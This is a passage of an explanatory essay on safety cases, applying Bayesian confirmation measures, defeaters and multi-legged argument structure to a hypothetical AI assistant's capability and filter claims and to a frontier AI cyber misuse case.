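# How far a test result supports particular components of a multi-part safety argument

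## What a multi-part safety argument is made of

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and researchers have recently begun to write them for AI systems. The argument usually has many parts, and a single test rarely bears on all of them equally. How far a test result supports one part rather than the whole argument is a question for the philosophy of science as much as for safety engineering.

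In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release an AI assistant and argues that it will not help anyone cause a certain serious harm. The developer gives two reasons: (A) the model lacks the ability to help with that harm, and (B) a filter stops requests for such help. Testers then attack the model and filter together for several weeks and get no harmful help.

The top claim of this argument is that the assistant will not help anyone do the harm. A and B are two of the argument's components. A component is any claim below the top claim that the argument relies on, including stated assumptions. The testers' result seems to support the top claim, but it is harder to say what it shows about A or B. A model with no dangerous ability behind a filter that never worked would have produced this result, and so would a dangerous model behind an excellent filter. The developer may want to write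 in the safety case that testing confirmed both components, but it may have confirmed only one of them, or only the top claim.

### Where safety cases come from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists the automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that have since adopted it. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), safety cases began to include an explicit argument in the 1970s, when the "structured safety case" had to explain how a system's design and the checks during its development combine to make it safe. The idea that the argument itself should have a visible structure of claims supported by evidence dates from the 1990s. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which also covers security and other critical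 properties.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system is safe when its failures must be extremely rare. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with commercial aircraft. Catastrophic failures must be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best prediction gives it only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. Testers would therefore need about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running at once would take more than a century. Testers need far fewer hours if they have other grounds for confidence beforehand. An engineer who is already 95 per cent confident that the software contains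 no critical faults can conclude from *n* hours without failure that another 10*n* are likely. That earlier confidence needs its own support, such as a mathematical check of the program against its specification, which adds further claims to the argument.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that aircraft designers specify behaviour in advance, whereas developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) discover what a model can do after training it. Much of the safety argument therefore rests on evaluations, which are tests of what the model does. Feakins and colleagues object to this practice, arguing that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes fail to crash. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton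 and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute list how far anyone can rely on capability evaluations as an open problem. If a few evaluations support most of an argument, it is important to know which of its claims each one supports.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

Two notations are common for such arguments. The first, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples ranging from "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation" to "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a reference to something outside the argument, such as a report on the hardware's reliability. CAE uses "argument" in a narrower sense, for the explanation of why the evidence or lower claims support the claim above them, for instance by going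 through the subsystems one at a time.

The second is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls claims "goals" and shows them as rectangles, the reasoning between them as parallelograms, and references to evidence as circles. The two notations otherwise have much in common.

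| Element | CAE | GSN | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Claim | Goal | "The filter stops requests for such help" |
| The argument step from lower claims to a higher one | Argument | Strategy | "Argue from the model's limits and from the filter" |
| A reference to a result or document | Evidence | Solution | The testers' report |
| A claim that the argument asserts without support | Assumption | Assumption | "The testers were as skilled as any likely attacker" |

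A finished chart has the top claim at its head and evidence or assumptions at its ends. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that the chart records an argument but does not make it true. The group asks for only one claim in each box. "The model is incapable and well filtered" makes two claims, and putting them in one box would hide the division between them, which the testers' result puts in question. Even separate boxes do not show how much support each claim provides. Placing two goals under a higher one means claiming that the two together are sufficient, and the group calls the combination indivisible. The group also warns that when several pieces of evidence sit under one goal, the contribution of each may become unclear, and it suggests adding an intermediate layer with one goal for each piece.

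A component is a claim in the argument, whereas a safeguard is a part of the system that reduces harm, such as the filter. Component B is a claim about the filter. Component A involves no safeguard because it concerns something the model cannot do, and the assumption about the testers' skill concerns people outside the system. Switching off the filter may make the system dangerous, but removing B changes only the argument, which may still hold without it.

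That depends on how the components combine. A conjunctive argument needs all of its components to be true, while a disjunctive argument needs only one. Taken literally, the developer's argument is disjunctive, even though "and" joins its two reasons. A model without the ability gives no harmful help even if the filter is broken, and a filter that stops every such request prevents harmful help even if the model has the ability. A and B are then two legs, or separate lines of argument for the same claim. A small change of wording would make the argument conjunctive. A could say only that the hardest stage of the harm is beyond the model, and B only that the filter stops questions about the easier stages. If help with any stage counts as harmful help, the top claim would then need both components to be true.

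Both versions of the developer's argument could look the same on a chart, because core GSN treats every line of support under a goal as required, even where the author has drawn two separate strategies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the same point about logical assessment in general in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Several subclaims may deal with different circumstances, or they may deal with the same circumstance in diverse ways, in which case confidence can grow as they accumulate. Logical assessment treats both cases as a conjunction, which is partly why Bloomfield and Rushby now assess probability separately.

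### From what a test measured to what a component says

Evidence enters an argument through a step that engineers call evidence incorporation. In its simplest form, the step links a piece of evidence directly to a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to use two claims instead of one. The first is about "something measured" and only describes what the evidence is. The second is about "something useful" and states what the evidence means for the system.

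Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example comes from software testing. The measured claim is that a set of tests reached a specified level of coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, which engineers regard as hazardous because a fault could cause it to run. To infer the useful claim from the measured one, engineers need a theory of testing and often a side-claim, which is a condition the inference depends on. In the 2025 version of the example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a side-claim that the testers measured coverage on the code the machine executes, not on the source code.

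Sun and Kelly (2012), in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases*, make a similar distinction, using "evidence assertions" for the minimal statements that one can draw from the source data. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds that such statements are about the evidence, not the system. This distinction is hard to maintain, though. One of the group's own examples gives the failure rate of a hazard as one in 100,000 per hour, which already reads like a claim about the system.

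A wartime story that Bloomfield and Rushby retell shows most clearly what happens when someone skips the second step. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would save the most aircraft, and it had counts of bullet holes in planes that had come back from combat: 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. Because these planes had all survived, the counts measured how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The figures were sound, but armouring the fuselage because it had the most holes would have meant moving from "damage" to "survival" without an argument for the move.

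In the invented example, the measured claim is roughly that these testers, using these methods over these weeks, got no harmful help from the model and the filter together. That claim is about the whole system, while component A is about the model and component B is about the filter, so each component needs a second step with its own side-claims. For B, one side-claim would have to be that it was the filter that stopped the testers.

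The argument must also address whether the report can be trusted. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous vehicles and drones, require evidence both to appear to demonstrate the claim and to be trustworthy. Trustworthiness needs its own evidence, such as competent staff and traceable records, and they concede that evidence about evidence could become "horribly recursive". In practice the argument has to stop somewhere and rest on an assumption.

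### Reasons to doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Writers on safety cases distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for example that the testers were beginners or gave up too early. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a record of an ordinary user getting the harmful help.

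Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of undercutting that is easy to apply to AI. A safety case that relies on random tests also needs the claim that the test oracle, which decides whether the outcome of a test is correct, is sound. The evidence for this claim is that engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system. That evidence seems fairly strong, but a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and they have, slightly. The old validation doesn't show how the oracle performs on the changed requirements, so without further information Bloomfield and Rushby give it no value as evidence for the claim. The testers in the invented example might likewise have attacked an earlier version of the model.

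The 2021 edition of GSN lets a reviewer aim a defeater at any box in a chart or any line between boxes. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against the common error of attacking valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference from it. The testers' report, for example, could be accurate and the inference from it to B could still fail. A doubt about evidence low in the chart can also defeat the top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a cyber misuse case that includes the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. A significant doubt about the evidence for that claim defeats the whole case unless someone can remove or reduce the doubt.

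### Probability before and after evidence

We can express confidence in a claim as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior probability, written P(C), is someone's confidence in a claim C before seeing a piece of evidence E. The posterior probability, written P(C | E) and read "the probability of C given E", is their confidence after seeing it.

Suppose a warehouse holds 100 fire extinguishers, 80 of which work. An inspector picks one at random, so the prior probability that it works is 0.80. Its gauge reads normal. All 80 working extinguishers give a normal reading, and so do 5 of the 20 faulty ones, so the posterior probability that this one works is 80/85, or about 0.94. The reading supports the claim that the extinguisher works, in the sense that it makes the claim more probable.

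Now suppose that every gauge in the warehouse sticks at normal. All 100 extinguishers then give the reading the inspector sees, so the posterior is 80/100, the same as the prior, and the check has added nothing to the inspector's confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a high posterior in a safety case may likewise reflect a high prior to which the evidence added little, so an assessor should look at the change from prior to posterior. The size of that change depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

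The probabilities in a real safety case are judgments by the people who assess it, since there is no warehouse to count. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgments and prefer grades such as low, medium and high. Even with grades, confidence before a test has to be kept separate from confidence after it. If the assistant's developer has high confidence in component A after testing, the next question is how much confidence the developer had before.

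## When a test result counts as support for a claim

A reader of a test result in a safety case may want to know whether the claim is now probable, or whether the test made it more probable. These questions can have quite different answers. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the first idea "firmness", and philosophers of science now call the second "relevance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars in philosophy, AI and the psychology of reasoning have repeatedly had to restate the distinction.

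### Probable claims and supported claims

A model evaluation can fail to support a claim even when the claim is highly probable. Suppose reviewers are already 98 per cent sure that a small language model lacks the ability to help with some harm, and it then declines every direct request for such help. If they think a capable model would have learned to decline too, they should still be 98 per cent sure.

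A test result can support a claim that remains improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe a test that detects a disease in everyone who has it but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. One per cent of the population has the disease. Out of 1,000 people, all 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are well. A person who tests positive therefore has a chance of 10/109, or about 9 per cent, of being ill. The result makes illness about nine times as probable as before. It also lowers the probability that the person is well from 99 per cent to 91 per cent, so that claim is still highly probable even though the evidence counts against it.

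When psychologists ask people for the probability of illness in cases like this, the average answer is about 85 per cent. The usual explanation is that people ignore how rare the disease is. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the explanation that people report how strongly the evidence supports the claim, even when asked for a probability. If so, readers of a safety case could easily make the same mistake and treat a strongly supported claim as a probable one.

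With general claims, it is especially easy to confuse making a claim more probable with making it probable. Maher (2005) points out that observing one thing of a kind with a certain property cannot, in general, make it probable that everything of that kind has the property. One failed attack on a filter may slightly raise the probability that all attacks will fail, but it can't by itself make that probable.

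A decision about release depends on how probable the claims are after all the testing, while the contribution of a particular test is how much it changed those probabilities. To check whether a result supports a claim, a reviewer can ask whether the opposite result would have counted against it. For example, a developer cannot consistently take the absence of successful attacks as evidence that the safeguards work if it would also have taken successful attacks as evidence that they work, because staff noticed the attacks.

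### Measuring the change

There are several ways to measure how much a result changes the probability of a claim. In the formulas below, C is the claim, E is the result, and ¬C means that C is false.

- Difference: P(C | E) − P(C)
- Ratio: P(C | E) / P(C)
- Likelihood ratio: P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)
- Kemeny-Oppenheim measure: [P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)]

John Maynard Keynes proposed the ratio in 1921, and Ellery Eells proposed the difference in 1982. The statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which he called the weight of evidence. This measure came out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Taking the logarithm puts the neutral point at 0, so results that support the claim get positive values and those that count against it get negative ones. Writers often take the logarithm of Keynes's ratio for the same reason.

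The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying the odds before a result by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. In the medical example, the odds of illness start at 1 to 99. A positive result is certain if the person is ill and has a probability of 0.1 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the odds become 10 to 99.

The measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952 uses the same two probabilities as the likelihood ratio. If L is the likelihood ratio, dividing the top and bottom of the Kemeny-Oppenheim formula by P(E | ¬C) gives (L − 1)/(L + 1), which rises whenever L rises. The two measures therefore always rank results in the same order, and *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* calls such measures "ordinally equivalent". The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure has a tidier scale, from −1 to 1.

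The other measures can give different orders. In the following invented example, three claims in a safety case each gain support from a different test.

| Claim | Before | After | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny-Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10 | 11 | 0.83 |
| The filter works | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.80 |
| The logs are complete | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 | 0.83 |

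The claim about the filter gained far more than the other two when measured by the difference. When measured by the ratio, the claim about the model's ability gained most and the claim about the logs hardly gained at all. The likelihood ratio is the same for the ability and log claims, and slightly lower for the filter claim. It is so high for the logs because the test reduced the probability that they are incomplete from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, which is a large change for anyone who worries about the remaining doubt.

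This disagreement arises only because the claims started from different probabilities. For a single claim with a fixed prior, every one of these measures rises with the posterior, so they all rank any two results in the same order of support. An engineer choosing between two tests of the same claim can therefore ignore the problem, but it matters when comparing support for different components of a safety case, since the components will rarely have the same prior.

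If two test results are independent of each other both when a claim is true and when it is false, the likelihood ratio gives each test the same credit whichever was run first. Suppose the claim starts at a probability of 0.01 and each result has a likelihood ratio of 11. The probability rises to 0.10 after the first result and 0.55 after the second. The difference measure therefore gives the first test 0.09 and the second 0.45, and the tests would swap scores if the developer had run them in the other order. The likelihood ratio is 11 for each test in either order, and the logarithms of the two ratios add up to the logarithm of the combined ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that only the likelihood ratio and its ordinal equivalents have this kind of independence from earlier results while also meeting some basic conditions.

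That doesn't settle the matter, because other appealing conditions single out other measures. Some philosophers defend the difference. Others prefer to divide the rise in probability by the largest possible rise. In the table, this gives 0.09 for the model's ability, 0.80 for the filter and 0.90 for the logs, the reverse of the order by ratio. Few philosophers defend the ratio as a measure of relevance. Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, showed that no single measure makes all the important arguments in this field valid. Some philosophers think the measures capture different things that are all worth knowing. If they are right, a safety case that ranks its components by support needs to state which measure it uses.

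### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases, uses these measures where evidence enters the argument. An assessor accepts the step from a piece of evidence to the useful claim about the system, not the measured one about the test, when the weight of the evidence passes some threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby then use the posterior probability to express confidence in the claim. They check support first so that a claim cannot be accepted on a high prior alone.

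Their advice on choosing evidence follows from the formulas. Engineers should look for results that would be surprising if the claim were false, since a small P(E | ¬C) makes the likelihood ratio large. If they already have one result, they should look for a second that, even given the first, would be surprising if the claim were false. After a long series of successful tests, one more success would hardly be surprising even if the claim were false. Analysing the code without running it could reveal faults that the tests were bound to miss, so a clean result there would add more support.

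Validation results sometimes carry no weight, as with the test oracle that engineers validated before the requirements changed. Bloomfield and Rushby compare how probable the old results are if the oracle is sound for the new version of the system with how probable they are if it isn't. Without more information, they see no difference, so the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is zero. This is perhaps too strict, because a carelessly built oracle would be more likely to fail on both the old and the new requirements. Still, the comparison draws attention to the change in requirements, which the phrase "extensively validated" would have hidden on its own.

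Bloomfield and Rushby expect weighing evidence to help largely because it makes assessors consider the prior and the possibility that the claim is false. Rough grades, which they prefer to numbers, are enough for that. They also suggest asking about likelihoods, because people usually find it easier to judge how probable an observation is given a claim than how probable the claim is given the observation. In the 2022 report they allow numbers for "what if" experiments, in which assessors try different values to see how much their judgment depends on them, but they do not want a numerical score to become a rigid criterion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly reports that putting numbers on confidence in a cyber misuse case was difficult, although the attempt could improve the safety case.

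Putting numbers on judgments can also reveal inconsistencies. Keynes's ratio equals both P(C | E)/P(C) and P(E | C)/P(E). Suppose an expert says that a result would raise a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the ratio 1.8. If the expert also says that the result has a probability of 0.9 both overall and when the claim is true, that makes the ratio 1, so at least one of these judgments has to change.

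Bloomfield and Rushby's most recent version takes a middle course, in which experts choose one of six grades, from "certain" to "very surprised", and each grade has a stand-in number. If an expert starts out neutral (0.5) and becomes confident (0.9), the base-10 logarithm of Keynes's ratio is 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest trying another measure. However, the highest possible value from a neutral start is 0.30, which would require complete certainty. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change from neutral to confident, because the odds have become nine times higher.

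They also argue that the choice of measure makes little difference in practice, because assessors look for strong evidence and all the measures are likely to agree on which evidence is strong. This seems doubtful for claims that were already probable. If a claim starts with a probability of 0.90, Keynes's ratio cannot exceed 1.11, however good the evidence is. A fixed threshold on that ratio would reject the test of the logs in the table, although the test removed nine-tenths of the doubt. Engineers often have good reasons to believe a claim before they test it, so the likelihood ratio looks like the safer choice for a threshold.

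### Modest and strict claims

How much support a result gives also depends on how strong the claim is. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get harmful help from an assistant, and none succeeds. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of succeeding, which is the system's failure rate. If that rate is 1 per cent, the chance that none of the 300 attempts succeeds is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.049.

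| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 |
| 0.1% | 0.741 |
| 0.01% | 0.970 |

The clean result is about 15 times more probable at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent than at 1 per cent, so someone who began with even odds between those two rates would end up 94 per cent confident in the lower one. It is only about 1.3 times more probable at 0.01 per cent than at 0.1 per cent, so someone who began with even odds between those rates would end up only 57 per cent confident in the lower one.

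If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the testers should expect about three failures in 300 attempts, so seeing none would be surprising. At 0.1 per cent they should expect 0.3 failures, and at 0.01 per cent 0.03. A clean result is the most likely outcome at both of the lower rates, so it does little to distinguish them. The testers would need about 3,000 clean attempts to favour 0.01 per cent over 0.1 per cent by a factor of 15. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many attempts, so testing alone is impractical for establishing rates like one in a billion.

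Whether a test result usefully supports a component can depend on how the component is worded. Taken literally, the claim that the filter stops requests for harmful help means that its failure rate is zero. At that rate, 300 attempts without a failure are certain, but this is only 1.03 times as probable as the same result at a failure rate of 0.01 per cent. The result can give good support to a claim that fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds, but it gives almost no reason to prefer "never" to "very rarely".

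*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a choice developers face. They can claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all and accept lower confidence in that claim, or they can claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a certain percentage and have more confidence in it. Most developers would presumably like to state the stronger claim with the confidence warranted by the weaker one. A clean test report makes this easy, because they can cite the same report as evidence for either claim.

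### When nobody has specified the alternative

The 300-trial example compared one specific failure rate with another. The likelihood ratio for a single claim needs P(E | ¬C), the probability of the result if the claim is false, and a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is 0.01 per cent, and the only alternatives are 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent. One assessor thinks that if the claim is false, the rate is nine times more likely to be 1 per cent than 0.1 per cent. For a clean result, this assessor's P(E | ¬C) is 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 × 0.741, or about 0.118, and the likelihood ratio is about 8. Another assessor thinks that if the claim is false, 0.1 per cent is nine times more likely than 1 per cent, and gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

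Both have done the arithmetic correctly and agree on the test, the result and the claim. They disagree about how much the result supports the claim because they disagree about the alternatives, and both may have little evidence about those. This is the main objection to treating the strength of support as a property of the test result. The problem is more serious for AI systems than for the invented trials because nobody has a complete list of the ways a claim about a model could be false.

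Whether a result supports a claim or counts against it can depend on the alternatives to that claim. Good imagined that we live in one of two worlds. One contains 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other colour and a million other birds. The other contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from our world, and it is a black raven. This observation is consistent with the claim that all our ravens are black, but it counts against the claim because picking a black raven is about ten times more probable in the second world, where one raven is white. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this example that assessors should consider alternative claims and may need further evidence to rule them out.

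The best reply to the objection is to name the rival explanations and compare the claim with each of them separately. The two assessors agree that the clean result is about 20 times as probable at 0.01 per cent as at 1 per cent, and 1.3 times as probable as at 0.1 per cent. A safety case can report both figures. The assessors still disagree about how probable each rival was before the test, but they can argue about that using other evidence.

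A specific rival also makes the likelihood less a matter of opinion. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, holds that scientists should set their subjective likelihoods according to physical probabilities, adding further hypotheses where necessary to obtain one. We can calculate a definite probability of 300 clean trials from the rival "the failure rate is 1 per cent" if we assume the trials are independent, but not from "the claim is false". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methods that work by ruling out alternatives are most credible for experiments, where researchers can control interfering factors, and it is less clear how well they work for broad theories whose alternatives form no orderly set. Safety cases contain claims of both kinds. A claim about a filter's failure rate on a fixed set of attacks is close to an ordinary experimental hypothesis,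 whereas a claim that a model has no harmful goals is much harder to compare with a definite list of rivals.

In the assistant example, the testers' clean result may be only weak evidence that the filter works. A clean result would be about as likely with a broken filter if the model lacked the ability, or if the testers lacked the skill to exploit the broken filter, so the likelihood ratio against each of these explanations is only about 1. The result strongly favours a working filter only over the possibility that the filter was broken, the model was capable and the testers were skilled.

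A result can also support several incompatible explanations at once. When antibiotics fail to cure an infection of unknown origin, a bacterial cause becomes less probable, and various viral diagnoses may all become more probable. To decide between them, a doctor needs a test whose expected result depends on which virus is present.

Naming rivals cannot help with explanations that nobody has thought of. In *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, Grigorova and Maibaum separate two meanings of "weight". The first is how far the evidence favours a claim over a competing hypothesis, which a likelihood ratio can express. The second is how complete the evidence is compared with everything relevant, which depends on how many relevant tests engineers have done and how many remain. This meaning also goes back to Keynes but is not his ratio measure. Grigorova and Maibaum recommend deliberately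 varied tests that aim to eliminate alternatives, and they want any assessment of confidence to record the completeness of the evidence as a separate value. A clean result might favour a claim by 15 to 1 over the one rival the testers had in mind while five other known rivals remain untested, and a single score for the weight of the evidence would not show this.

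## How support passes from parts to the conclusion

Suppose further tests of the assistant's model raise the probability of component A, that the model lacks the dangerous ability, from 0.5 to 0.9. How far this raises the probability of the top claim depends on the probability of component B, and on whether the argument needs both components or only one. In the table, A and B are assumed to be independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other.

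| Probability of B | Top claim if the argument needs both | Top claim if the argument needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Rises from 0.45 to 0.81 | Rises from 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 0.2 | Rises from 0.10 to 0.18 | Rises from 0.60 to 0.92 |

If the argument needs both components, the rise in A's probability raises the probability of the conclusion in proportion to the probability of B. If it needs only one, the increase is proportional to the probability that B is false. Support for one component therefore matters most when the others are strong in a conjunctive argument, or weak in a disjunctive one. Reliability engineers use the same multipliers in some of their importance measures, which rank the parts of a system.

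### When every component has to be true

The probability that components A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B | A). If they are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), so the probability is P(A) × P(B). This product rule extends to any number of independent components. If each component has a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.81 for two components and about 0.35 for ten.

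Another rule, the sum of doubts, does not require the components to be independent. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. A conjunction is false only if at least one component is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the components' doubts. Adding the doubts double-counts cases in which two components are both false, so the sum may be too high but is never too low. If two components each have a probability of 0.9, each has a doubt of 0.1, so the probability that both are true is at least 0.8. It is exactly 0.8 only if they cannot both be false.

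At the other extreme, A and B might be false in exactly the same circumstances, perhaps because a single mistake would falsify both. The probability that both are true is then 0.9. This dependence helps an argument that needs both to be true, because overlapping doubts reduce that probability less than separate doubts would.

Strictly, both rules are about the probability that all the components are true. If the components together guarantee the top claim, the top claim is at least that probable, because it might be true even if a component is false.

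*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both rules to a fragment of its cyber misuse case. The fragment's conclusion is that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The three main claims are that monitoring detects new attacks within one day, that staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and that the system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. Each claim has a side-claim about its evidence, and another side-claim covers the step from the three claims to the conclusion, so the fragment has seven parts.

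With illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three main claims given their evidence, and similar figures for the side-claims, the product rule gives about 0.2 for the conclusion. The doubts add up to more than 1, so the other rule gives a minimum of 0, which tells a decision-maker nothing. The paper then works backwards from a target of 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion. If all seven parts are equally probable, each needs 99.27 per cent by the product rule and 99.29 per cent by the sum of doubts. The two rules nearly agree because, when doubts are small, two components are rarely false at once. (The paper lists independence among the assumptions of the sum-of-doubts bound, but the bound holds without it.)

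According to the paper, developers are likely to find 99.3 per cent extremely hard to reach for claims like these. The fragment is also only a small part of the whole case. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 parts would need about 99.95 per cent in each.

The arithmetic also limits how much one test can raise confidence in the conclusion. If all seven parts each have a probability of 99.3 per cent, a test that made one of them certain would raise confidence in the conclusion from 95 to only 95.7 per cent. With the illustrative probabilities, raising the detection claim, the weakest component, from 0.6 to 1 would raise the conclusion from about 0.20 to about 0.33. The conclusion would still be improbable because the doubts about the other components remain.

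Under either rule, adding a claim that is at all doubtful lowers the score, so a case that states its assumptions scores lower than one that leaves them unstated. At least part of the fault lies with the shorter case rather than the rules, because its score omits doubts that still exist.

The paper also raises the concern that the three main claims are not independent, since all of them may depend on the same staff and budget. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product doesn't need independence here. The claim about updating the safety case measures time from detection, so its probability already assumes that detection has happened, and the claim about going offline likewise assumes the earlier steps. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these gives the exact probability that all the claims hold. For the three main claims with their own side-claims, the result is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56,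 or about 0.22. This figure is low because of the doubts about the claims, not because they were assumed to be independent.

### When one leg is enough

A disjunctive argument fails only if all its legs fail. If the legs are independent, the doubt about the conclusion is the product of the doubts about the legs. For example, if confidence in each of two such legs is 90 per cent, the doubt about the conclusion is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so confidence in the conclusion is 99 per cent.

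Now suppose that both legs of the assistant argument assume the testers were as skilled as any likely attacker. The developer is 95 per cent confident of this, and counts both legs as failing if it is false. For each leg to have a 90 per cent chance of holding overall, its chance of holding when the assumption is true must be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. Each leg then has about a 0.053 chance of failing when the assumption is true, and if the legs are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is about 0.0028. The conclusion therefore has a probability of 0.95 × (1 − 0.0028), or about 94.7 per cent.

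The doubt about the conclusion is now 5.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, although confidence in each leg is unchanged. Doubts that coincide weaken a disjunctive argument like this one, although they strengthen a conjunctive one. Nearly all of the 5.3 per cent is doubt about the testers' skill, so further legs that rest on the same assumption could never bring confidence above 95 per cent. Evidence that established the testers' skill would raise it to 99.7 per cent.

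Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged if it supports the same claim in more than one way. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used two legs for the software in its primary protection system, and a British defence standard suggested combining logical proof with statistical testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, define two arguments as independent if 90 per cent confidence from each gives 99 per cent from both, but doubt that real arguments often meet this definition. Engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use may also start to doubt their formal specification, because a poor understanding of the system could have caused mistakes in both.

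Bloomfield and Littlewood separate doubt due to limited evidence from doubt about assumptions. Suppose a testing leg gives 90 per cent confidence in a claim if its assumptions hold, and the engineers are 90 per cent confident that they do. If the engineers cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions fail, their confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. More testing can raise the first figure, but this leg can never give more than 90 per cent confidence while the doubt about its assumptions remains.

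The engineers then add another testing leg with the same figures but different assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood are again cautious and count two sound legs as no better than one. Confidence is then 0.9 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two testing legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
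| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (they fail independently) | 89.1% |

Combining the testing leg with a proof that the software contains no faults gives much higher confidence. If the proof's assumptions are 90 per cent probable and independent of the testing assumptions, confidence rises to 98.1 per cent. A sound proof leaves no statistical doubt, so the engineers need the tests only in case the proof's assumptions are false.

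A test result can also support one leg of the argument while refuting the other. A single failure of a kind the proof claimed to rule out reduces confidence in the proof to zero. The testing leg may still hold, because one failure in 6,636 demands (occasions on which the system has to act) supports a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99 per cent confidence. The argument then rests on the testing leg alone, even though the test met its target.

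Engineers could try to choose legs whose assumptions are unlikely to fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be possible, but they expect that each leg would then have to assume less, and would therefore probably need more evidence to reach the same level of confidence.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument for the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. One leg is testing, with an oracle to judge each outcome. The other is formal verification, a proof that the system meets its specification. The most favourable result is that the tests show no failures and the verification succeeds.

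The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which probabilities depend directly on which others. A faulty specification makes an unreliable system more probable, and usually makes a faulty oracle more probable too. The test results depend on the system and the oracle, while the outcome of verification depends on the system and the specification. Littlewood and Wright make the following assumptions:

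- With a correct oracle, the tests are independent and the chance of passing them all follows from the system's failure rate, as in the 300-trial example.
- A faulty oracle never reports a failure.
- Verification against a faulty specification always succeeds.
- Verification against a correct specification can wrongly reject a perfect system or wrongly pass an imperfect one, with probabilities that an expert supplies.

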